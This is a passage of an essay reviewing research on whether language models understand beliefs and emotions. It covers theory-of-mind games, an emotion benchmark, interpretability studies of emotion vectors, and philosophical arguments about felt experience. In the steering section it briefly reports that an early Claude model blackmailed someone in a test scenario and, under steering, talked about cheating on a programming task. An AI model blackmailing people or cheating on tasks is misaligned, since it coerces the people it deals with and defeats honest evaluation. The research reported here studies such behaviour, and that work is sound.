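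This is less damning than it looks, because predicting a fiftieth "rock" after forty-nine others only takes the ability to continue a list. The high prediction scores are therefore weak evidence that the models knew anything about the opponent. Random play is also the textbook strategy for this game, because no opponent can exploit it. The models may have played randomly because they had read about that strategy, even though it is a poor choice against an opponent this predictable.

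The gap reversed in a model trained to reason, which played the right response more reliably than it could state why. The model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a regret of 0.07, slightly better than the counting program's, although it predicted the opponent's moves only 64 percent of the time. Its skill was narrow, since its regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent's moves depended on its own moves.

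### Telling a teammate what he doesn't know

A better test would require a model to work out what someone believes and act on it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the model and its teammate B play against C and D. In one round, B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag, and a right answer earns the team a point. Before that, the model can pass, or it can spend half a point to tell or ask another player something. It should tell B about the ball, because B would otherwise say "apple". If B had stayed in the room, telling him would waste half a point.

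Ackerman tested how well 28 models released since May 2024 could judge what others knew. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but several later ones matched a group of ten people. When models could write out their reasoning first, even many of the older ones did well, and the best were nearly perfect.

Ackerman also asked some of the models direct questions about the same rounds. Without written reasoning, they correctly identified what a mistaken teammate believed 99.7 percent of the time. But in rounds where they had to distinguish a true belief from a false one, they chose the right action 64 percent of the time. They tended to tell B things he already believed. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the questions were about mistaken teammates, while many of the wrong actions involved teammates whose beliefs were true. In rounds that depended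 on whether B had seen the last change, the gap was much smaller, with 95 percent of questions and 89 percent of actions correct.

The models apparently had trouble working out beliefs from a story and choosing a move in the same step. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed, and kept the rules and payoffs, the score rose from 64 percent to 97. If the errors had come from an assistant's habit of volunteering information, or from confusion about the rules, they should have persisted after that change.

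Rounds about the model's own ignorance were harder. If the model's character leaves the room while others stay, the contents of the bag may change, and Ackerman counts asking the teammate as the correct move. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance, though some recent ones matched people with it. The scoring is questionable, because asking guarantees half a point while passing earns a whole point if nothing has changed, so a player who thinks a change is unlikely should pass. But the models were also right only 62 percent of the time when asked directly about their own knowledge. They seem to overlook the possibility that their information is out of date, which is different from knowing this and failing to act on it. According to research that Ackerman cites, children also learn to recognise this kind of ignorance later than other people's false beliefs.

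### Making someone believe something

In the usual Sally-Anne test, a model reads how Sally came to have a false belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce the belief themselves. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't persuade them with words. To give Sally a false belief about where the marble was, it would have to let her see the marble in one place, send her out and then move it. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or combined up to three such tasks.

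For every goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal came true and asked the models questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs. A model passed the question version only if it got every question right.

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
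| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of the models show a large version of the familiar gap between what they can state and how they act, but GPT-5 does not. It was also the only model to outperform the human participants, 40 people who had passed two screening tasks and did the task by dragging items around a screen. However, its success varied more than theirs with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, which shouldn't matter to someone reasoning about beliefs.

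GPT-5's answers were also a surprisingly weak predictor of its actions on the same task. It achieved the goal 82 percent of the time when it answered every question correctly, and 73 percent of the time when it got at least one wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at problems that call for action. Another possible reason is that a model can choose a plan that is easy to track when it acts, but has to follow someone else's story when it answers questions. In either case, a test with only questions would have underrated GPT-5.

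### Naming a feeling and responding to it

All of these games are about who knows what. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* uses *FACET*, a test of 480 items about emotions in Chinese and English. In some items, nine models from 2025 had to identify or predict an emotion, choose a suitable action or judge how serious a crisis was. In others, they replied to someone in distress, and the researchers compared the replies in pairs to rate the models the way chess players are rated.

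GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models on the items with right answers in both languages, scoring 63 percent in Chinese and 54 percent in English, but it ranked ninth in the Chinese dialogues and eighth in the English ones. Kimi K2 had middling scores on the items with right answers but ranked second in the Chinese dialogues and first in the English ones. GPT-5 won 1.4 percent of its English comparisons with Kimi K2 that didn't end in a draw.

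One user had prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out the contrast between how he had treated the colleague's wife and how he had treated her. The researchers attribute GPT-5's response to assistant training, which they think rewards safe templates and what they call "solution-output mode".

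That explanation fits the detailed scores fairly well. GPT-5 did worst on sounding natural and matching the user's mood, but in English it came second at helping people cope. A friend who answers grief with a numbered list may understand the grief but respond to it badly. GPT-5's bottom score for empathetic understanding in Chinese is harder to explain this way, since those ratings were supposed to reflect whether a reply captured what the user felt.

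Every model had difficulty recognising hidden emotions, a problem that more polite replies wouldn't fix. In one item, a woman has caught her husband deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks how happily he and the ex are chatting and asks whether she should leave them to it. The expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. No model got more than 58 percent of such items right in Chinese or 38 percent in English. The marking was strict, because the models had to match the experts' choice from 62 emotions exactly. The same rule applied to openly expressed emotions, but nearly all the scores for those were higher.

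A good listener also adjusts to the speaker. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, imagine a student, John, who writes to a professor in a panic one day and full of confidence another. The professor might give the same advice both times but would reassure him first when he was panicking. The researchers built psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people and found that most of the variation was between posts by the same person. They then gave three models questions about values, along with one of six typical profiles of the user. The replies were nearly the same whatever the profile.

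This criticism is compatible with that of Fang and colleagues, who faulted models for letting a user's biography affect their answers. Fang's questions were about strangers, whose feelings don't depend on who is asking. A model therefore has to work out when the user's situation matters. It may also be right to give everybody much the same answer to a question about values, so the finding would be more worrying if the users had been asking for comfort.

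### Whether the gap is only a matter of performance

Defenders of the models can reply that these are failures of performance, not competence. Their best evidence is the reminders in SimpleToM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from mediocre to nearly perfect at predicting behaviour when shown its own earlier answer, so it evidently could draw the inference. But the reminder also indicated that what Mary knows was relevant, and seeing this without help is a good part of understanding people. Behaviourists also require a *disposition* to respond correctly, and a model that needs a reminder each time has at most the ability.

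Assistant training may explain some of the gaps better than others. It could well explain GPT-5's lists, and a tester could check by telling GPT-5 to reply as a close friend would. Harry and colleagues add a reason to suspect the training. They found that reward models, which score replies during post-training, scored the same reply differently depending on the user's profile. For one vulnerable user, one reward model gave its highest scores and another gave its lowest. Training on such scores wouldn't consistently teach a model how to treat someone who is anxious. But assistant training doesn't obviously explain why a model answers as if Emily's neighbour will know about the snake. It even helped in rock, paper, scissors, where the chat versions of Llama-2 played slightly better than the plain versions despite predicting the opponent slightly less well.

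People have gaps like these too. A doctor who knows the risks of lung cancer may still smoke, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. We still say they understand cancer and sunk costs, because a craving or a reluctance to waste money explains their behaviour. No comparable motive explains why a model predicts that Mary will report the mould. A closer human parallel is the tendency, in adults as well as children, to assume that other people know what we know. A similar tendency in models would explain the direction of their errors, though people rarely make such errors in stories this simple.

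For a more direct comparison, Saxena and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly's research on people with certain clinical conditions, who can correctly say what others believe but fail to use those beliefs to predict what will happen. These people's understanding of other minds is better described as partial than as absent or intact, and the same is true of the models that answered well but acted badly.

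It doesn't fit GPT-5 in the study by Slater and colleagues, where acting was no harder than answering. A behaviourist could be fairly content with that result. A functionalist would want to know why success at one predicted success at the other so poorly, since if GPT-5 used a single record of what Sally believes for both, it should get both right or both wrong. Chance errors could account for some of the mismatch. GPT-5 might also keep one record and read it unreliably, or use separate methods for describing beliefs and for changing them, and we can't determine which from its behaviour alone.

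## What has been found inside models that process emotion

GPT-5's answers and actions did not show whether it keeps a single record of what Sally believes. Researchers who study emotion have looked for such records directly, by reading and altering a model's internal activity.

### Where a model settles on an emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, gave ten open models short accounts people had written about events in their own lives. One writer felt pride after baking a delicious strawberry cobbler, and another felt fear when facing a housemate who had a knife. Each model had to pick the writer's emotion from 13 options, and its answer matched the writer's at least about 40 percent of the time. Other people who read the accounts matched the writer about 50 percent of the time.

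The researchers then trained probes to read the emotion from each layer of the model, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the probes improved up to about layer 10 and hardly at all after that. A slightly more complicated probe could recover much more of the emotion from the earlier layers, so the information was already there. The middle layers seem to put it into a simpler form.

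Activation patching pointed to the same layers. Copying the output of a layer's attention unit (all its attention heads together) from a frightening account into a proud one could change the answer to fear in layers 9 to 11, but mostly failed in other layers. Disabling attention units harmed the model's answers most in those three layers and very little in later ones. Layer 9 was also the first layer where the model attended mainly to the emotionally important words. The other nine models showed the same concentration in their middle layers.

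Which layers matter most depends on the task. When Llama had to repeat the first word of an account instead of identifying the emotion, the final layers mattered most. But knowing which layers determine the model's answer about emotion doesn't explain how they do it. Layer 10 could contain a concept of relief or a rule for answering "relief" whenever something bad ends.

Tak and colleagues analysed only the accounts where the model's answer matched the writer's, at least 2,700 for each model. This makes sense for studying how the process works when it succeeds, but it probably favours easy accounts, where a crude rule and a good concept would lead to the same answer. The unusual accounts that would distinguish the rule from the concept are more likely to be among those the researchers left out.

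### Changing who was responsible

If Alfonso's own complaint forced his supervisor out, appraisal theory predicts pride instead of relief. Tak and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on appraisals like this one, using only Llama 3.2 1B. The writers had rated their own events on a list of appraisals, which made the following experiment possible:

1. Train a probe to predict each appraisal from the model's activity. This gives a direction for pleasantness, one for how far someone else was responsible, and so on.
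2. Remove from each direction whatever it shares with the other appraisals. Call the remainder *z*.
3. While the model reads an account, replace its activity *x* at layer 9 with *x* + β*z*/‖*z*‖. A positive β raises the appraisal, a negative β lowers it, and a larger β in either direction makes a bigger change.
4. Compare the emotions that the model names before and after.

| Change at layer 9 | Answers that became more common |
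|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Someone else more responsible | Anger |
| Someone else less responsible | Guilt |
| More pleasant, and someone else less responsible | Pride, with no joy at all |

Tak and colleagues describe the experiment as turning sadness into guilt by making the model represent the writer as more responsible. In their detailed results, however, they make the model represent other people as less responsible. The two changes are similar but not identical, since a bad event that nobody else caused might be the writer's fault or just bad luck, and sadness would be the better answer for bad luck.

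The table should encourage functionalists, because we would expect these results if the model worked out emotions from what people want and whom they blame. The same changes produced implausible results when made in early layers and had little effect in late ones, so layer 9 wasn't just transmitting whatever change was made to it.

Raising pleasantness might instead raise joy directly, without the model inferring joy from pleasantness. In Llama's earlier and middle layers, the direction for pleasantness points partly the same way as the direction for joy. The second step removes what pleasantness shares with other appraisals, but not what it shares with emotions. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions inside the model, or that the emotion may even come first.

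### Finding a direction for relief

Sofroniew and colleagues studied a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 emotion words, including "relieved", "guilty" and "brooding", and found a direction in the model's activity for each:

1. Claude wrote twelve short stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property. It wasn't allowed to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so it had to convey relief through what a character did, said and noticed.
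2. The researchers ran the model on these stories and recorded its activity from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the activity over all 1,200 stories for an emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation in a set of emotionally neutral conversations, since these had little to do with emotion.

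The result for each emotion is called an emotion vector. Because the stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, the vector for relief can't simply represent a topic such as fallen trees. If Claude followed its instructions, the stories also didn't contain the word "relieved", so the vector can't come from that word either.

But Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors capture what Claude associates with each emotion, including any clichés. The researchers also ran the model on a large collection of other documents, and each vector responded most strongly to passages that expressed the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to emotions that a message only implied, such as sadness when a user wrote that their dog of fourteen years had died that morning and they didn't know what to do with its things.

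These concepts seem to come mostly from pretraining. The researchers applied the same vectors to the model as it was before post-training and found broadly similar patterns. Post-training made concepts such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before the assistant's replies, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The assistant's polite manner therefore isn't the source of the concepts, though it may affect which ones are active.

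### One digit in a message about Tylenol

In one of the researchers' messages, a user says they feel really great, have just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and have no more pain, and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared two versions that differ by a single digit, one with a safe dose of 1,000 mg and the other with a potentially fatal dose of 8,000 mg.

The early layers showed no systematic difference between the two messages. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at the higher dose, and the difference peaked just before the model began its reply. In their summary, Sofroniew and colleagues report a similar test with a range of doses. As the dose rose, the vector for "afraid" became more active and the vector for "calm" became less active.

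This is some of the best evidence against the idea that models respond only to emotional words. Nearly every word in the message suggests happiness, and the digits 1 and 8 have no particular emotional tone. The model has to combine the number with the drug's name and what it learned about safe doses in training. A critic could call this another rule, linking large doses to alarm, but doctors use that rule too.

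The researchers interpret the "terrified" activity as an assessment of the situation, in preparation for a concerned reply. The example doesn't show that the model knows how the user feels, because the user feels great. Someone who fully understood the user would register both the danger and the good mood that hides it.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether models keep track of what different people feel. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions and a later sentence referred back to both. When the text returned to a person who was calm, for example, the activation of the "calm" vector rose again in the later layers, while that of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A model needs to do something like this to grasp that Alfonso is relieved and the colleague at the next desk is sad.

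### What a map of emotions is worth

Sofroniew and colleagues also calculated the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the second runs roughly from mild to intense ones. Psychologists call these dimensions valence and arousal. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

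The researchers say these numbers aren't particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect how people use words, might produce a similar map from the same stories or even from the emotion words alone. "Grief" and "sorrow" would end up close together because people use them in similar sentences. Nicole Rust, a neuroscientist, also writes in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* that similar patterns for "sad" and "dreary" aren't very interesting by themselves. A human-like map is therefore weak evidence that a model has a concept of emotion. The Tylenol result is better evidence, because changing one digit in a message would hardly move it on a map built from word associations.

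Du, Lu and colleagues made a different kind of map in *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2026. They used 2,180 short video clips chosen to provoke emotions. One model watched the clips, and a text-only model read descriptions of them. In each round, a model compared three clips or descriptions and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two.

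The two models made more than 12 million such choices. An algorithm gave each clip 30 numbers that best predicted which clip a model would pick. Clips that people associate with the same emotion tended to cluster, with gradual transitions between clusters, for example from amusing to frightening clips. Many of the 30 numbers matched a human emotion category, and some combined a category with a dimension such as valence.

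Du told the journalist 赵 (2026), in *硅基生命？*, that a model asked to label clips directly may only be repeating labels it learned in training. The odd-one-out task doesn't ask for labels, but a model could still use them. It could label three clips "fear", "fear" and "joy" without writing the labels down, then pick the third. The researchers calculated the resulting map from the model's choices, not from its internal activity, although people have described it as a map inside the model. It is behavioural evidence about how the model groups emotions, and two models that work very differently inside could produce the same map.

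The researchers also had brain scans of five people who had watched the same clips, and they tested whether clips close together on the map produced similar brain activity. In regions involved in social thinking, including the temporoparietal junction, the map from the model given the videos matched the similarities in brain activity at least as well as people's own emotion ratings did. According to 赵, the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the clips' appearance, amount of movement and general meaning.

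This makes it less likely that the map reflects only the scenery, but it doesn't show that the model and the brain work in the same way, because two systems can represent the same clips as similar for different reasons. A map can also outperform people's ratings because ratings are a crude measure. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests this explanation and attributes the models' sensitivity to emotion to regularities in human expression, not to any experience.

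In that earlier version, the model given the videos also predicted brain activity better than the one given written descriptions of them. Du and colleagues took this as evidence that learning from images gives a model a more brain-like grasp of emotion. A simpler explanation may be that the people in the scanner also watched the videos, and written descriptions leave a lot out. Separating these explanations would require giving both models the same descriptions and scanning people while they read those descriptions.

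### From concepts to choices

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a model's map of emotions affects what it does by asking Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities. They gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more Claude tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

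The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it read only half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equal rival would win about 77 percent after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference. Steering also affected misconduct. In a test scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed someone 22 percent of the time without steering, 72 percent when steered towards "desperate", and never when steered towards "calm".

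The vectors affect behaviour, often in the direction we'd expect from the emotion. But these experiments concern what Claude chooses, and someone could be strongly influenced by dread while being poor at noticing it in others. A better test of understanding would be to weaken the vector for one emotion, such as guilt, and see whether only judgements about that emotion suffer. Tak and colleagues came nearest to this by measuring judgements about other people, but they disabled whole sets of attention units rather than the concept of one emotion.

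### Emotions that last for a passage

The emotion vectors in Claude mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage and the words that come next, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may then return to representing Claude's.

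The researchers also found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other person's. The "speaker" directions apply to the user during the user's message and to the assistant during its reply, and they work much the same way for two invented characters. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant.

To look for something longer lasting, the researchers generated conversations in which a character had a known emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On conversations it hadn't seen, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the character was hiding the emotion and 39 percent of the time when the topic was neutral. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

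Despite its initial promise, the probe responded very weakly overall to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated conversations. They did find a direction for situations in which a character hides an emotion, such as staying outwardly calm when most people would be angry.

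The researchers don't rule out a lasting emotional state that their methods missed. The model may not need one, though, because it can look back at any earlier part of the conversation. If a reader forgets how a character felt in chapter two and turns back to check, we would still say the reader understands the character. A lasting state matters more to whether Claude *has* emotions, since people's emotions usually last longer than the sentence they're reading.

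### A concept of fear and a state of fear

Sofroniew and colleagues call the behaviour they found "functional emotions". Rust defends this use of "emotions" by comparing it with "memory". People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without thinking that it reminisces. She still thinks a different word would cause less confusion, if anyone could find a good one.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term because they think the vectors don't do enough of what emotions do. They describe two functions of emotion, interpreting a situation in light of its context and reorganising how the whole system responds to it. They would accept an emotion without feelings, facial expressions or a racing heart, so their objection isn't that Claude may feel nothing.

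They give Claude partial credit for interpretation. But they point out that fear doesn't have one consistent signature in the human brain. Brain activity during fear varies between people, and it varies within one person between fear of an exam and fear of a dog. A single, reliable vector for fear therefore seems to them more like a representation of what the word "fear" means than an instance of fear.

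The method may exaggerate this contrast. Averaging over 1,200 stories always produces one vector for each emotion, however much the individual stories differ. Averaging many brain scans of frightened people would also produce a single picture. The vectors' success on other documents shows that the stories have something in common, but not that every case of fear looks the same inside Claude.

Goldenberg and Gross's other point is stronger. When someone is afraid, their attention narrows, and they decide about the threat faster, remember frightening things better, and become more inclined to run. Goldenberg and Gross consider these changes part of the fear, not effects of it. They say nothing comparable happens in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the output as any other information in the context might. The model does the same fixed sequence of calculations for each token whether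 or not the "terrified" vector is active.

A model that runs a fixed sequence of calculations could still change how it processes text, because its attention units can weight earlier words differently when its activity changes. The wiring of a frightened person's brain also stays much the same during the fright. When researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, Claude interrupted itself, wrote in capitals and talked openly about cheating on a programming task. This looks like a change in how it worked through the task, but may be only a change in style. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether the "terrified" vector makes a model attend more to threats and less to everything else, and for how long. Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of lasting changes across several systems would persuade them. They don't require a body, and give the example of a threatened crowd, whose attention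 can narrow although no single brain contains the crowd's fear.

Even if Claude has only representations of what emotions mean, those representations could still be evidence that it *understands* emotions. A therapist can understand a client's phobia without sharing it, and she would be worse at her job if her own attention narrowed and she wanted to run. Her concept of fear is also more useful if it stays the same from one client to the next, so the consistency that makes the vectors unlike emotions makes them more like concepts.

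The vectors also meet some of the functionalist's conditions for a concept, because they respond to many kinds of situation and affect what the model does. There is less evidence that they explain the model's success at judging what people feel. Goldenberg and Gross therefore give a reason to doubt that Claude has functional emotions, but someone who thinks Claude understands emotions could accept their description of it.

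### The author and the characters

The vectors aren't specific to the assistant. Claude represents the user's fear, its own character's fear and a fictional sailor's fear in much the same way. A sceptic can also object, then, that Claude keeps track of a cast of characters as a novelist does, without being any of them. Goodfire's *the shape of stories inside neural networks* likewise describes models that track changing emotions as they process simple stories.

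Sofroniew and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that the vectors still matter. When someone asks Claude for help, one of the characters carries out the task, so what the model represents about that character's emotions affects real decisions. They compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about how a character feels influence the performance. This is a good reason to take the vectors seriously when predicting what Claude will do, but it doesn't answer the objection that an actor can play Othello without being jealous.

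Comparing Claude to a novelist is a poor objection to the claim that it understands emotions, because novelists are among the people we most readily credit with that understanding. Nobody thinks Jane Austen misunderstood embarrassment because she wasn't feeling it when she wrote Mr Collins's proposal. If Claude tracked its characters' feelings as well as she did, that would be strong evidence that it understood them. A deflationist would have to add that Austen could do this only because she had been embarrassed herself, which raises the question of whether understanding an emotion requires having felt it.

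A model could be excellent at predicting characters in stories and mediocre at predicting people, because characters have clearer motives than most people and tend to react in ways that a reader will recognise. Sofroniew and colleagues took their vectors from stories that Claude had written to convey one emotion each, which makes them clearer than most fiction. Tak and colleagues used real events, and their much smaller models matched the writers less often than human readers did. A vector that works well on stories may not work as well on a friend's ambiguous text message.

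### Character in Aristotle's sense

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that models have emotion concepts that influence their behaviour, but argues that they lack what they would need to have character in Aristotle's sense, meaning settled dispositions (*hexeis*). Courage, for example, is a settled disposition to fear the right things to the right degree, and people acquire it by facing danger repeatedly.

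Language models lack a stake in what happens. A sentence about a low battery need not change what a model does, but a robot with an empty battery stops. Models also lack a past that changes how they respond. An assistant may look up earlier conversations, but Zare doubts that this is enough for gratitude, which involves a lasting sense of having been helped. The system would also need a model of itself that connects its history with values it keeps. Shame, for example, involves thinking badly of the person one has been and worrying about one's future standing.

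Zare proposes ways of testing for these conditions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude registered, during a long programming session, that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In Zare's version of this situation, researchers would compare an agent whose quota is really running out with one that only reads that its quota is running out. If only the real shortage changed how the agent planned, this would suggest that the agent had something at stake and wasn't just drawing on knowledge of how people behave when they run short.

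Researchers could also test whether a disposition is stable by pushing a model's internal state away from its usual response for some time, then stopping and watching how it recovers. Recovery alone would prove little, because any system may drift back once the pushing stops. They would need to compare the model with a second one that behaves the same way in ordinary tests but for a different reason, such as an instruction in its prompt. Even a difference between the two wouldn't show that the disposition was good, because bad dispositions such as cowardice can also be stable.

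Zare also concedes to deflationists that a model could inherit all the rich relationships between fear, anger, joy and shame from human writing without having any emotional life. Steering doesn't refute this, because altering any concept that helps a model predict text will change the text it produces. The concession is reasonable, but it concerns whether a model has emotions, not whether it understands them. Learning from human writing how emotions relate to each other is a large part of understanding them.

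A representation of someone else's emotion can be correct or incorrect, because Alfonso is either relieved or he isn't. The writers in Tak and colleagues' study reported what they had felt, so a model that guessed pride when the writer felt shame was wrong. Zare says that emotion representations, unlike beliefs, can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. This may be right about an agent's own fear, but the claim needs changing when the question is whether a model understands other people's emotions.

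Most of what Zare finds missing is therefore unnecessary for understanding other people. A model could judge Alfonso's feelings well without a battery, a past or a reputation. But part of the Aristotelian argument applies. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom includes seeing what matters in a particular situation, which Zare separates from deciding what to do. Two agents with the same policy can act differently because one has misread the situation. Reading situations well is a skill, and a person who has it doesn't lose it when an irrelevant detail changes. Llama 3.2 90B, which did much worse on the emotion test when given an irrelevant biography of the user, might contain a good internal direction for relief and still lack a settled disposition to use it when someone is relieved.

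## Whether understanding an emotion requires having felt it

If Jane Austen had to have felt embarrassment to write Mr Collins's proposal, a model that has never felt anything lacks something she had. The best-known argument for this kind of view is about colour. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind.

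### Mary in mourning

Suppose instead that Mary knows every fact about grief but has never lost anyone. She knows how grief affects sleep and appetite, has read thousands of letters from widows, and can predict that a particular widower will set the table for two by mistake. Then her brother dies, and she says she'd had no idea. A widow who told her last year that she couldn't understand may now say that she can. If Mary didn't understand grief despite knowing every fact about it, then a model that knows less and has no feelings must not understand it either. More training text wouldn't help, because Mary already knew everything text could teach her.

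Many philosophers accept that Mary changes but deny that she learns a fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Earl Conee held that she gains acquaintance with it, much as someone who has read everything about Prague gets to know the city by going there.

If Mary learns a fact, her earlier understanding of grief was incomplete. Of these readings, this one is the least favorable to the claim that language models understand emotions. But Mary could already predict everything that grieving people do, so the new fact doesn't improve her predictions. Jackson originally went further and held that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects (hence "epiphenomenal"). If so, a therapist wouldn't need to know them to predict what her client will do or say.

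The ability reading should worry behaviourists more, since they think understanding is an ability and Mary lacked some abilities. If we work out what other people feel by putting ourselves in their place, being able to imagine grief helps us understand them. Mary didn't need this method because she knew everything. For real people, a single bereavement may teach what they would otherwise have to learn by reading a great many letters. On this reading, having felt grief is an excellent source of understanding, but other sources could replace it.

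If Mary gains acquaintance when her brother dies, then before his death she was like a biographer who had never met her subject. We don't usually say that such a biographer fails to understand the person, and the biographer may understand him better than some people who knew him personally.

The widow is probably using "understand" to mean something like "have been through it". In that sense, a model that feels nothing doesn't understand grief, however well it scores on tests. Neither does a gifted therapist who has never been bereaved, though a widower who always says the wrong thing to other widowers does. This is an ordinary use of the word, but Mortillaro and Schlegel use it differently, defining understanding an emotion as reasoning about its causes and consequences.

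### Caring about someone and understanding them

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022) that no technical progress will let a machine replace the empathy of doctors and nurses. They think a machine might become good at cognitive empathy but not at affective empathy, which requires feeling. A patient who has just learned that he has cancer wants someone to be concerned about him, and they think it would be wrong to offer him an imitation.

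Anat Perry (2023) emphasises effort in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy*. People have limited time and emotional energy, so a friend who spends an evening listening to you shows that you matter to her. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening and would give the same attention to anyone.

These are good reasons to think that a model's sympathy is worth less than a friend's. But they would apply equally to a machine that judged everyone's feelings perfectly, so they don't show that a model judges feelings poorly. In people, too, caring and understanding can each occur without the other. A devoted father may be baffled by his teenage daughter, and a con artist may read a lonely widow's feelings accurately without caring about her.

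Halpern's work on doctors includes another argument, that emotions guide attention, which does bear on understanding. A doctor who feels uneasy when a patient jokes about his test results may realise there is something to ask about. Another doctor could know just as much about frightened patients and never think to use that knowledge. Models showed a similar weakness in SimpleToM, where they often failed to use information they had about a character until reminded of it. But Halpern's argument is about attention in people, and something other than a feeling might direct a model's attention, as reminders evidently can.

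According to the argument from the body, people understand one another's feelings by simulating them. On this view, you wince when you see someone trap a finger because your brain partly re-creates the pain, which is how you know how much it hurts. Lin agrees that models lack the kind of body and stable internal state that would support "experiential understanding", but thinks it doesn't follow that they only manipulate symbols. If simulation were the only way to understand pain, people who had never felt any should be unable to judge it in others.

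### People who have never felt pain

Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested this prediction in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), they studied 12 people with a rare inherited nerve condition, who showed no discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure or a temperature of 50 degrees. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how much somebody else would be hurt by events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally, and they were about as likely to see pain in people's faces.

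The patients did differ from the other viewers when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar or a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips contained no visible or audible sign of pain. The patients gave lower and more varied ratings and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

People who lacked bodily pain still knew what hurts and could recognize pain in a face, but they underestimated it when they had only the event to go on. A likely explanation is that people talk a lot about dentists and very little about treadmills, so the patients could learn about the first from others but had to estimate the second for themselves. The lack of a face doesn't explain the difference, since the question about the dentist didn't include one either.

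Patients with higher scores for emotional empathy judged others' pain to be greater, but people who could feel pain showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues suggest that strong empathy can make up for the missing experience of pain. This weakens any defense of language models based on these patients, because emotional empathy is itself a feeling. The patients had presumably known fear, loss and disappointment, and the best judges among them may have drawn on these.

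CORDIS's *Brainimaging technique can be used to assess empathy* describes how the same team later scanned 13 such patients and 13 other people while they looked at pictures of painful situations and pained faces. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula responded to other people's pain in both groups. Because the patients had never felt pain themselves, activity in these regions can't simply be a replay of the observer's own past pain.

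### Colour without sight

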